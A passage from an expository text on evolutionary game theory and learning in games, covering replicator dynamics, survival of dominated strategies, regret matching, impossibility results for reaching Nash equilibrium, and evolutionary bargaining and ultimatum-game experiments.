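Dominated strategies also die out under the replicator equation, provided that every strategy is present at the start. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) traces this result to a 1980 proof by Ethan Akin. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators whatever their shares of the population, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If 99 players in 100 cooperate at first, fewer than one in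 200 still do after ten units.

Mailath adds that once a dominated strategy has almost disappeared, any strategy that is dominated in the remaining game will disappear too. Step-by-step deletion can therefore happen in a population without any reasoning. This matters for the argument with Elster, because such deletion seemed to require long chains of reasoning.

Selection is much less effective against a strategy that does worse only in some circumstances and equally well in the rest. For example, a shopkeeper who would fight a price war against a new rival loses by it only if one enters. Mailath analyses such a game, in which rivals do best to stay out whatever the shopkeeper would do. Suppose that nine rivals in ten stay out at first, that half the shopkeepers would fight, and that a fight costs a shopkeeper as much as entry costs a rival. Shopkeepers who would fight do worse than the others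 as long as some rivals enter, but the share of rivals who enter is also shrinking. Under the replicator equation, the share of shopkeepers who would fight falls only from 50 to about 47 percent.

Backward induction would rule out all of these fighters. Mailath concludes that evolutionary models in general give little support to backward induction. He regards this as partly a success, because theorists already doubted backward induction in long games. If agents learn only from what happens to them, the predictions of backward induction are doubtful wherever equilibrium play leaves a threat untested.

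### Populations that never settle

None of these theorems guarantees that a population will settle at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is one third of each. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the population spirals in to this equilibrium if winning adds more to a player's payoff than losing subtracts. If the two are equal, the population circles the equilibrium forever. If losing subtracts more, it spirals outwards until nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and so on. Experimenters have produced such cycles in the laboratory, and biologists have reported them among lizards.

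The unequal pennies game, played between a population of row players and a population of column players, also circles for ever. Let p be the share of row players who show heads and q the share of column players who do. The replicator equation gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 1)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

The quantity p(1 − p)q(1 − q)³ stays constant along each path. It is largest at the equilibrium, p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, so populations that start anywhere else never reach it. However, their average frequencies over a full circuit equal the equilibrium values. The odds of heads among the row players grow at the rate 4q − 1. Since these odds return to their starting value after a full circuit, 4q − 1 must average zero, so q averages 1/4. By the same argument, p averages 1/2. A researcher who pooled data from many circuits would therefore find the frequencies that the theory predicts, even though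 the frequencies at any single moment would usually be different.

This failure to settle is typical of mixed equilibria between separate populations. According to Mailath, the replicator equation brings two populations back to an equilibrium after every small disturbance only if that equilibrium is strict, and a mixed equilibrium never is. His example is a version of Hawk-Dove in which traders bargain either boldly or cautiously. If any trader may meet any other on neutral ground, bold and cautious traders coexist in stable proportions. If every deal takes place in one trader's shop, and traders can behave differently as owners and as visitors, the mixture becomes unstable and the traders move towards a convention in which owners are bold and visitors cautious, or the reverse. So whether selection supports a mixed equilibrium can depend on whether the players can tell their roles apart.

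Hofbauer and Sandholm cite proofs that no reasonable evolutionary rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

### How dominated strategies can survive

Under the replicator equation a strategy gains users only through those who already use it, so a rare strategy gains them slowly. But people sometimes think of a strategy for themselves. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider rules with four properties:

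1. Behaviour changes smoothly as payoffs and shares change.
2. Strategies that pay better tend to grow faster.
3. The population does not rest while somebody could gain by switching.
4. If the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some players will discover it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that under any rule with these properties, a dominated strategy survives in some games. This is true even though the requirements seem modest and the third and fourth make the players more alert than pure imitators.

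They show how this happens with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss is larger than a win, so that play keeps cycling. They add a fourth strategy, a twin of scissors that earns the same payoff. Players are as likely to move towards the twin as towards scissors, so the two become equally common. Then they lower the twin's payoff by a small fixed amount. The twin is now dominated, because scissors always does slightly better. But when many players are using paper, the twin still earns far more than paper, so players keep switching to it. Under several common rules and from most starting points, the share of players using the twin keeps rising above one sixth, however long play continues.

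The dominated twin survives only because play keeps cycling. If play settled, payoffs would settle too, and even very simple players would eventually abandon the twin. A prisoner's dilemma with only two actions cannot produce such a cycle, so defection takes over under all these rules. The prediction that dominated strategies disappear is therefore reliable in this simplest case but not in larger games that cycle.

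Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice that a strategy is dominated will avoid it, but they doubt that people can always notice this in a complicated game with many participants. Conscious evaluation affects the outcome here, because a player who compared scissors directly with its twin would drop the twin at once, whereas one who merely moves towards strategies with high current payoffs may keep returning to it.

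Imitation alone does not always eliminate strictly dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a class of rules, including the replicator equation, that eliminate all such strategies, and showed that elimination can fail outside this class. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that it can fail even among imitators if their way of copying favours rare or common strategies, because this advantage can make up for a dominated strategy's lower payoff. People who tend to follow the majority, for example, favour common strategies.

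### Rare mistakes and the safer equilibrium

When a game has several strict equilibria, all of them are stable, and which one a population reaches depends on its history. Mailath gives the example of workers who each choose high or low effort. In a team of two, a worker who chooses low effort gets 3 whatever the other does. A worker who chooses high effort gets 5 if the other does too, and otherwise nothing. High effort has the higher expected payoff only if more than 60 percent of the workforce choose it. Below that share, workers switch to low effort until everyone chooses it, although everyone would be better off if all chose high effort.

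Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked what happens if players also keep making occasional mistakes or experiments. Suppose that ten workers meet in random pairs, that each switches effort by mistake once in 100 periods on average, and that between mistakes everyone adopts whichever effort level pays better. If all are choosing high effort, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to make low effort the better choice, and this happens about once in 500,000 periods. If all are choosing low effort, it takes seven simultaneous mistakes to make high effort better, and this happens about once in 860 billion periods. In the long run, the workers therefore spend more than a million periods at low effort for every period at high effort.

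As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at low effort approaches 100 percent. Low effort is the safer choice, meaning the better one for a worker who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose high or low effort. Mailath and colleagues found that the safer equilibrium prevails in the long run in symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, even when the other equilibrium would be better for everyone. High effort is riskier in larger teams, because one slack member is enough to spoil it. If shared high effort paid 8 instead of 5, high effort would be the safer choice in a team of two but not in a team of three.

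Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. They optimise in a limited way but need no common knowledge. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that his model also favours the safer equilibrium in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria.

A population can take an extremely long time to reach the equilibrium that these results predict. With 100 workers instead of ten, and everything else the same, the move from high to low effort would take more than 10⁵⁰ periods. No real workforce lasts that long, so its history would still be the better guide to which equilibrium it is in. Mailath points to a model by Glenn Ellison in which the population moves much sooner because players meet only their neighbours. A few mistakes can change one neighbourhood, and the change can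 then spread.

James Bergin and Bart Lipman showed that if mistakes are more likely in some situations than in others, a suitable pattern of mistakes can make any strict equilibrium prevail. For example, if workers find high effort easier to learn than low effort, high effort may prevail after all. To predict which equilibrium will prevail, a researcher therefore needs to know the payoffs, how often people make mistakes, and which mistakes they make.

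### What takes the place of a goal

In these models the payoff is whatever makes a strategy spread. For animals this is reproductive success, or fitness, and for people it may be success in being copied. The models do not require conscious evaluation, nor do they require players to have clear goals and consistent preferences, which are two of Elster's three assumptions. They do require that whatever makes strategies spread stays the same for long enough.

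The behaviour that spreads may not be what anyone wants. In a population of doves every animal earns 2, but selection leads to a mixture of hawks and doves in which every animal earns 2/3. When behaviour spreads by copying, the payoff may not even measure what individuals care about. Suppose that the employees of a firm copy whichever colleagues receive the largest bonuses. Their behaviour will then tend towards an equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are bonuses, even if most of them would give up some money for shorter hours. An economist might therefore predict their behaviour better by knowing whom they copy than by assuming that they maximise their own welfare.

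As with other as-if models, a researcher has to identify this payoff without inferring it from the behaviour to be explained. Biologists can count offspring, at least in principle, but a researcher studying people has to find out whom they copy and what kind of success leads them to do so.

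## Theorems on learning by trial and error

In models of selection and imitation, a strategy spreads through a population because those who use it do well. Two firms that face each other year after year have no such population to draw on, so each has to adjust its behaviour based on its own results. Theorists have worked out where many rules for doing this lead. The simple rules do not reliably lead to Nash equilibrium, but some lead to correlated equilibrium, a weaker pattern in which a player who is told only her own part gains nothing by departing from it.

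### Replying to past frequencies

The oldest of these rules, fictitious play, dates from around 1950. A player counts how often her opponent has used each action, assumes he will keep the same frequencies, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Comparing actions this way is a form of conscious evaluation, though it relies on a crude forecast.

In the unequal pennies game, the row player shows heads whenever heads make up more than a quarter of the column player's record. The column player shows heads whenever heads make up less than half of the row player's record. Over many rounds, the row player's share of heads approaches 1/2 and the column player's approaches 1/4, their equilibrium values. But neither player ever randomises. Each plays long runs of heads and long runs of tails, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every move. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility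 of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, point out that only the averages match the equilibrium, which is also true of the populations that circle under the replicator equation.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the recorded frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that the frequencies can fail to converge in other games. In a simple version of his game, two players each choose red, green or blue. The row player gets 1 if the colours match. The column player gets 1 if his colour comes right after hers in the cycle red, green, blue, red. Each player otherwise gets nothing. In the only equilibrium, both choose each colour a third of the time.

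Suppose both start with red. The column player sees the row player choose red, so he moves to green. She stays with red until he has played green as often as red, and then she moves to green too. He waits until she has played green more often than red, then moves to blue, and so on. Each run of identical play has to outweigh a longer history than the last, so the runs keep growing, eventually by a factor of about 1.47 each time. A full cycle through the colours consists of six runs and takes nearly ten times as long as the previous cycle. Each colour's share of a player's past choices therefore keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent and never settles at a third.

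The players do better in this cycle than they would in equilibrium. One of them wins each round, so their combined payoff is 1 per round instead of 2/3.

### Regret matching

A player can also learn without forecasting anything. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule called regret matching, which uses only hindsight:

1. The player takes the action she has just used and picks out every past round in which she used it.
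2. For each alternative action, she works out how much more she would have earned in those rounds by using it, if the others had done exactly what they did.
3. She divides this sum by the total number of rounds so far. The result is her regret for not having used the alternative, and a negative result counts as zero.
4. She switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to its regret, and otherwise repeats what she did.

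The game of Chicken shows the rule at work. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that after ten rounds the row driver has just swerved for the sixth time, and that the other driver also swerved in five of those six rounds. She earned 32 in the six rounds and would have earned 35 by driving on, so her regret, averaged over all ten rounds, is 3/10. If the fixed factor of proportionality is 1/15, she will drive on in the next round with a probability of 2 percent.

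The rule requires her to know her own payoffs and the history of play, but not the other driver's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, found a variant that requires even less. The player knows only which actions she has and what she has earned. She uses the rounds in which she played an alternative action to estimate what it would have earned her in other rounds. She doesn't need to know how many other players there are or what they are doing.

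If every player follows regret matching, the long-run frequencies of the joint outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. To see why, let a be the share of past rounds in which both drivers swerved, b the share in which only the row driver swerved, c the share in which only the column driver did, and d the share in which they crashed. By driving on whenever she swerved, the row driver would have gained 1 in the first kind of round and lost 2 in the second. By swerving whenever she drove on, she would have lost 1 in the third kind and gained 2 in the fourth. She has no regret if

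a ≤ 2b and 2d ≤ c

and the column driver has none if the same holds with b and c exchanged.

If a referee picked one of the past rounds at random and told each driver only her own move in it, a driver who heard "swerve" would gain by disobeying only if a were greater than 2b. The conditions for having no regret are therefore the same as those for a correlated equilibrium, with the record of play taking the place of the referee. The drivers coordinate through their shared history, although neither models the other.

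A weight of one third on each of the first three outcomes and none on the crash satisfies all four inequalities. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to do either, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from driving on. Each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67, because they crash in one round out of nine. In the other two Nash equilibria, one driver gets 7 and the other 2. No Nash equilibrium gives the drivers a combined payoff as high as 10, so alternating among Nash equilibria could not give them an average of 5 each either.

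Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the record comes close to the set of correlated equilibria, but it need not settle at this particular pattern or any other single equilibrium. In Chicken the set includes outcomes that give a driver only 2 and others that give her 7, so the prediction is much looser than Nash equilibrium. Learning can also be slow. For a close relative of the rule, Hart and Mas-Colell show that average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. This is a problem if the payoffs change in the meantime, as Elster thinks they do in modern markets.

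Regret matching also depends on players sometimes repeating an action they regret. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, but go to different ones on the first day. If both always switch to the café that would have been better, they will miss each other every day. Each will still visit each café half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, so a researcher who checked only those frequencies would think they were playing the equilibrium. Under regret matching, one friend will eventually stay put while the other moves, and they will meet.

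### A weaker kind of regret

Ordinary regret is simpler. It is how much more a player would have earned by using one fixed action in every round. James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can make this regret vanish in the long run whatever the others do. In an easy method given by Hart and Mas-Colell, she chooses each action with a probability proportional to her ordinary regret for not having always used it.

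If all players have no ordinary regret, their record of play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to a single action before she is told which action to play, but she might still gain by deviating once she has been told. These two standards coincide when each player has only two actions, as in Chicken, but they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that two players tie in every round and use rock, paper and scissors equally often. Any fixed action would have won a third of the rounds, lost a third and tied a third, so neither player has any ordinary regret. Yet each would have won every round in which she played rock if she had played paper instead.

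Learners who eliminate only their ordinary regret may even keep using dominated strategies, such as Hofbauer and Sandholm's twin of scissors. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss earns −2, a tie earns 0, and the twin always earns 0.1 less than scissors. If the players tie in every round and use rock, paper and the twin a third of the time each, they lose about 0.03 per round on average. Any fixed action would have lost them at least 0.33 per round, so they have no ordinary regret, even though they use a dominated strategy a third of the time. This could not last under regret matching, because every use of the twin adds to a player's regret for not having used scissors, and that regret can vanish only if the share of rounds in which the player uses the twin falls to zero.

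### Why simple rules miss Nash equilibrium

Might some other simple rule reach Nash equilibrium in every game? In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on what everyone is doing and on her own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, regret matching and the replicator equation are all uncoupled, as is almost everything ordinarily called trial and error.

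In one of their examples, three players in a circle each show heads or tails. Each gets 1 if her coin differs from the next player's, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three mix 50:50. As in the unequal pennies game, each player's equilibrium mix depends on another player's payoffs. Player 1, for example, has to mix 50:50 to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. If one of player 3's prizes were slightly larger, the equilibrium might require player 1 to show heads 51 percent of the time, while the other two stayed at 50 percent.

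Suppose some uncoupled rule led to equilibrium in both versions of the game. In the second version, player 1 must stay at 51 percent when the others are at 50, because that is the equilibrium. Her own payoffs are the same in both versions, so she will respond to the same frequencies in the same way and also stay at 51 percent in the first version, where that is not the equilibrium. The same argument applies to every other frequency close to 50 and to the other two players. No player corrects her own departure from equilibrium, so some small departures will grow.

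The proof covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current frequencies of play. It does not assume that the players are rational or even that they try to improve their payoffs. Greater intelligence would therefore not help players who follow such a rule, unless it let them learn about one another's payoffs. Some special classes of game are exceptions to the result because players in them already have this information. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's.

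Hart and Mas-Colell compare their theorem with Aumann and Brandenburger's result that players are in equilibrium if each knows her own payoffs and what the others are doing, and replies optimally. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, but it may not be enough for the players to ever reach an equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not rule out rules that use everyone's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers all rules, coupled or not, under which play moves continuously and without chance and never leaves an equilibrium once it is there. It presents a game with two players and three actions each in which no such rule converges, in a strict sense, to the set of equilibria from every starting point. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies. If play from every starting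 point flowed steadily into the loop, the whole space, which has no hole, would shrink onto a ring. This is topologically impossible, just as a drum skin cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

This result has a narrow scope. The loop exists only because of exact ties among the payoffs, which almost no game has. Convergence in the strict sense also requires a quantity that falls steadily wherever play is out of equilibrium and is constant along the loop. Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, and this version covers a range of games near the original one, but it assumes that players do not change their strategies at any approximate equilibrium. For games without exact ties, they describe a rule that converges by selecting one equilibrium and moving play straight towards it, but somebody has to compute that equilibrium first.

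In large games, learners may be unable to reach a Nash equilibrium in practice. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that computing a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Later work showed that this holds even with two players. If learners quickly reached equilibrium in every large game, a computer could simulate them to solve every problem in the class efficiently. The result concerns the worst cases as games grow, and it does not prevent learners from reaching equilibrium in the pennies game, where two lines of algebra are enough to find it. Correlated equilibria are easy to compute even in large games, provided the games are written out in full, because they are defined by simple inequalities like those for Chicken.

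Learners might still get round this difficulty if each step were easy to compute and only the number of steps were enormous. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) describe two families of rules that reach equilibrium in every game without exact ties. They prove that the individual steps of these rules cannot be computed efficiently either, unless some widely held beliefs about hard problems are false. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches Nash equilibrium, but have proved this only for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium. They also show that the usual method of proof is unlikely to settle the general conjecture, so a rule with easy steps, but very many of them, may still exist.

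Play that never settles can be chaotic instead of cycling regularly. In chaotic play, tiny differences in where the players start grow until nobody can predict what they will do much later. Milionis and colleagues cite two such findings. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer (2002) found chaos when two simple learners played rock-paper-scissors, and Tobias Galla and Farmer (2013) found it in a wide range of two-player games with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs. The learning rules in these studies respond sensibly to payoffs, so chaotic behaviour in a market or a laboratory would not by itself show that the participants were failing to learn.

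### Searching at random

These impossibility results do not cover rules that involve chance, and several such rules do reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that when a game has an equilibrium without randomising, as Chicken does, players can reach one by experimenting at random and remembering only the last two rounds. For example, each driver might repeat her action if neither driver changed hers between the last two rounds and her own was a best reply to the other's, and otherwise choose at random. Eventually, by chance, the same driver will swerve in two successive rounds while the other drives on, and from then on neither will change.

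*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games that have many players relative to the number of actions each can take, and at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises. It proves that a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of these games.

*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) proposes a learning rule for mixed equilibria. Each player holds a hypothesis about what the others are doing and plays a nearly optimal reply to it. Every so often she compares the hypothesis with their recent behaviour, and if the evidence makes it too improbable, she picks a new one at random. Players who follow this rule are close to an equilibrium most of the time, even though they start without knowing one another's payoffs or strategies.

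Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, described a learning rule that does not even require a hypothesis. The player has a row of hats, each filled with tickets that name actions in different proportions. All day she draws tickets from one hat and does what they say, except when an occasional telephone call distracts her and she picks an action at random. In the evening she compares what each action earned during the calls with what the hat earned. If some action did clearly better, she picks a new hat, and any hat may come up. Otherwise she keeps the old one. She need not know that she has an opponent, yet in any two-player game, with suitable settings of the rule, two such players will be near a Nash equilibrium on almost any sufficiently late day.

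The method works because random search eventually brings the players near an equilibrium, where they seldom see a reason to change strategy. Occasionally a run of bad luck misleads one of them, and they leave it. The main proof shows that the players take much less time to find an equilibrium than to lose it again.

The search can nevertheless be extremely long. With three actions and ten tickets to a hat, there are 66 different hats and 4,356 pairs of hats. With ten actions, there are 92,378 hats and more than eight billion pairs. The players may have to try a great many of these pairs, each for a whole day. Foster and Young warn against reading the rule as a literal account of behaviour. The rule is a mechanism of the kind Elster demands, but it does little to explain equilibrium in a large game that people have played only a few hundred times.

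In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) let players explore less when they are doing well. Play then converges to a set of approximate Nash equilibria in any finite game, and the process favours some equilibria over others.

### Perfectly rational learners

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who reason. These players begin with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by the rules of probability, and maximise their own payoffs given those beliefs. If the beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even if they do not know one another's payoffs.

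John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 on that the condition about beliefs is the weak point. Suppose two players in a pennies game each care only about the current round, and each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. They update their estimates after every round, and one action then almost always looks slightly better than the other. Each player therefore shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither behaves in a way the other thought possible, so Kalai and Lehrer's condition fails.

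Foster and Young (2001) showed that better beliefs cannot always fix this. They replace the pennies with treats. B buys A an ice cream if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose that after ten rounds, B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if showing heads and showing tails are worth exactly the same to her at that probability. Her tastes could lie anywhere within a continuous range, so the probability of this is zero.

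Both players will therefore choose one action with certainty. If both were also good predictors, each would foresee the other's choice and reply to it. But in any pair of choices one player loses, and she would have chosen differently if she had foreseen the other's choice. So in every round at least one player predicts badly, and their play is never close to the equilibrium, which requires both to randomise. Foster and Young prove that the difficulty remains when players care about the future, whatever beliefs they start with and however they learn from past play.

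The limits on learning thus apply even to players who meet Elster's three assumptions of conscious evaluation, consistent criteria and clear goals. They lack information about each other's tastes, and they cannot get enough of it by watching each other, because each changes her behaviour in response to what she learns.

The proof depends on perfect optimisation, since a player who sees the slightest advantage in heads must show heads with certainty. Foster and Young's hypothesis testers avoid this problem because their replies are only nearly optimal. When two actions are almost equally good, they may use both, so their opponents can hold a correct belief about them. In a game like this one, players who optimise slightly less exactly can come closer to equilibrium than players who optimise perfectly.

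## Bargaining among agents that adapt

Learning rules often fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, but in bargaining even an equilibrium would settle very little. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each name the share of a harvest they want. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole harvest, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 percent are a Nash equilibrium, but so are 70 and 30, or 99 and 1. In each case, a party who asked for more would leave both with nothing, and a party who asked for less would get less. The Nash bargaining solution picks out one of these divisions using Nash's conditions for a reasonable division, but those conditions don't explain why agents who merely adapt would arrive at it.

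### A norm that nobody calculates

Young (1993), in *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, described how such agents could still reach the predicted outcome. Members of two populations, say landlords and tenants, meet in pairs and make demands. As in his model of conventions, each chooses the best reply to a random sample of the other side's recent demands, and occasionally makes a mistake.

If all landlords and all tenants have demanded 50 percent for some time, every sample contains only that figure and nobody has a reason to change. The same is true of any other division of the whole harvest, so any of them can become the norm. Which norm lasts depends on rare mistakes, as it did for workers choosing between high and low effort.

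Suppose the norm is 50-50 and a few tenants ask for 51 by mistake. A landlord who remembers them can either keep demanding 50 and get nothing when she meets such a tenant, or demand 49 and always get a deal. Demanding 49 gives up one fiftieth of her share, so she switches once more than 2 percent of the demands she remembers are too high. Mistakes in the other direction matter much less, because she would raise her demand to 51 only if about 98 percent of the tenants she remembered had asked for 49 or less.

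If the tenants also value their share in proportion to its size, they too lower their demands when 2 percent of demands are mistaken, and the 50-50 norm favours neither side. But if the tenants value a share at its square root, extra grain matters less to them the more they have. Going from 50 to 49 then lowers the value of a tenant's share by only about 1 percent, so fewer mistakes will make him lower his demand. Once enough tenants have done so, landlords can safely ask for 51, and the norm moves in their favour. The table shows what percentage of demands must be mistaken for each side to give up one percentage point.

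| Landlords' share under the norm | Landlords retreat at | Tenants retreat at |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 67 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 80 percent | 1.3 percent | 2.5 percent |

Below two thirds the tenants give way more easily, and above it the landlords do. The most durable norm therefore gives the landlords about two thirds, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. If x is the landlords' share, the product of the two sides' gains is x√(1 − x). It is largest where

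1/x = 1/(2(1 − x))

which gives x = 2/3. The left side is the proportion of her gains that a landlord loses per unit of harvest she gives up, and the right side is the same for a tenant. Maximising the product and balancing the two sides' readiness to retreat are the same calculation, but nobody in the model has to perform it. A landlord does not even need to know what tenants want.

Information affects the outcome because the retreat points are percentages of what a person remembers. If landlords remember twice as many deals as tenants, it takes twice as many mistakes to reach the same percentage. The balance is then at 2/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), which gives the landlords four fifths of the harvest. If the tenants remember twice as many, the harvest is split equally, because their better information exactly offsets their greater readiness to settle. If the same people were sometimes landlords and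 sometimes tenants, the two sides would have the same tastes and memories, and the norm would again be an equal split.

Later work changed the assumptions about the agents and found much the same result. Robles (2010), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, let agents differ in patience and found that patience adds to a side's bargaining weight in the same way. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, introduced agents who predict the other side's reply and respond to that. This helps them in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed about past deals, the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome as mistakes become rare.

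Although Young's agents do not reason about one another, they do evaluate their options, and the prediction requires their tastes to stay the same for a very long time. A society may keep a norm other than the predicted one for generations, just as the large workforce stays at high effort, so a researcher could find different divisions in two otherwise identical villages.

### What people do with an ultimatum

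In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, a responder who wants money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers the smallest amount possible.

Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran the game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Subjects divided 1,000 tokens in each of ten rounds, always in the same role but against a new opponent each time. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) lists the proposals from the first two rounds, rounded to tenths of the sum. The table below combines the four countries. The last column shows the proposer's average earnings as a share of the sum, counting refusals as zero.

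| Proposer asks to keep about | Proposals | Refusals | Proposer earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 105 | 16 | 42 percent |
| 60 percent | 57 | 11 | 48 percent |
| 70 percent | 25 | 13 | 34 percent |
| 80 percent | 13 | 8 | 31 percent |
| 90 percent | 13 | 8 | 35 percent |

Another 19 proposers asked for less than half. Almost nobody demanded close to the predicted amount, and responders usually refused those who did. Proposers who cared only about money would have done best by offering about 40 percent, so their offers may not have been generous, but this does not explain why responders refuse.

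These results are consistent with Nash equilibrium. If responders refuse everything below 40 percent, proposers do best to offer 40 percent, and responders who receive that offer lose nothing by being willing to refuse a lower one. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* therefore treats the ultimatum game as a failure of subgame perfection with selfish players, not of Nash equilibrium.

### Why selection spares the refusers

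Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether a population that adapts would ever learn to accept low offers in the ultimatum game. They reduced the game to a choice between a high offer, which responders always accept, and a low one, which they may reject.

| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer makes a high offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
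| Proposer makes a low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has the same structure as the shopkeeper's price war, with refusal in the place of fighting. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept a low one. The replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

As with the shopkeepers, the pressure on responders to accept low offers fades as those offers disappear, because of the factor 1 − x in the second line. High offers earn more than low ones as long as more than a third of responders would refuse a low one. If nine proposers in ten make high offers at first and half the responders would refuse a low one, eventually all proposers make high offers, and about 43 percent of responders would still refuse a low one. But if only half the proposers make high offers at first, and again half the responders would refuse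 a low one, the population ends up at the outcome that backward induction predicts.

In real populations, a few proposers might keep trying low offers. Responders who refuse them would then always earn slightly less than those who accept, and this small but constant loss should make refusers rarer. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise by assuming that some agents pick up a strategy suited to some other game. Noise among proposers does make refusers rarer, because it produces low offers, but noise among responders adds new refusers. When both kinds of noise are small, high offers can survive if the responders are at least about six times as noisy as the proposers.

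Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers, because people pay less attention when less is at stake. A responder has almost nothing to lose by making a mistake if she gets only tiny offers, or if she never gets a low one. When noise depended on the stakes in this way, and every strategy was equally common at the start, simulations of a fuller game with a pie of 40 units settled at an offer of 9. Backward induction predicts an offer of 1. When noise was fixed and equal on the two sides, the usual offer was 7, and it fell to 1 only when responders were much less noisy than proposers.

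The exact figure depends on the assumptions, and Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember it. In the small game, raising the proposer's reward for a successful low offer from 3 to 5 restores the backward-induction prediction, unless noisy responders are especially likely to refuse. Gale and colleagues also expect backward induction to prevail eventually, as random shocks push populations from one equilibrium to another, but this would take far longer than experiments last.

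### Learners who copy their own successes

Roth and Erev reached a similar conclusion with individual learners who know even less. Each learner has a number, called a propensity, for every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. The learner then adds whatever the chosen action earns to that action's propensity.

For example, suppose that a proposer can demand from 1 to 9 units out of 10, and her nine propensities start out equal and add up to 10. She has an 11 percent chance of demanding 5. If she does so and the responder accepts, the propensity for 5 rises from 1.1 to 6.1 and the total rises to 15, so the chance that she demands 5 next time is 41 percent. If she demands 9 and the responder refuses, her propensities stay the same. After a hundred successful rounds the total is around 500, and one more success barely changes her chances. Learning is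 therefore fast at first and slow later, as psychologists have found in people and animals.

This rule explains why the two sides learn at different speeds. A responder who accepts 1 unit adds only 1 to her propensity to accept such offers. A proposer who demands 6 and gets it adds 6 to her propensity to make that demand, while a refused demand for 9 adds nothing. Proposers therefore stop making very low offers before responders have learned to accept them, and responders then have few such offers to learn from.

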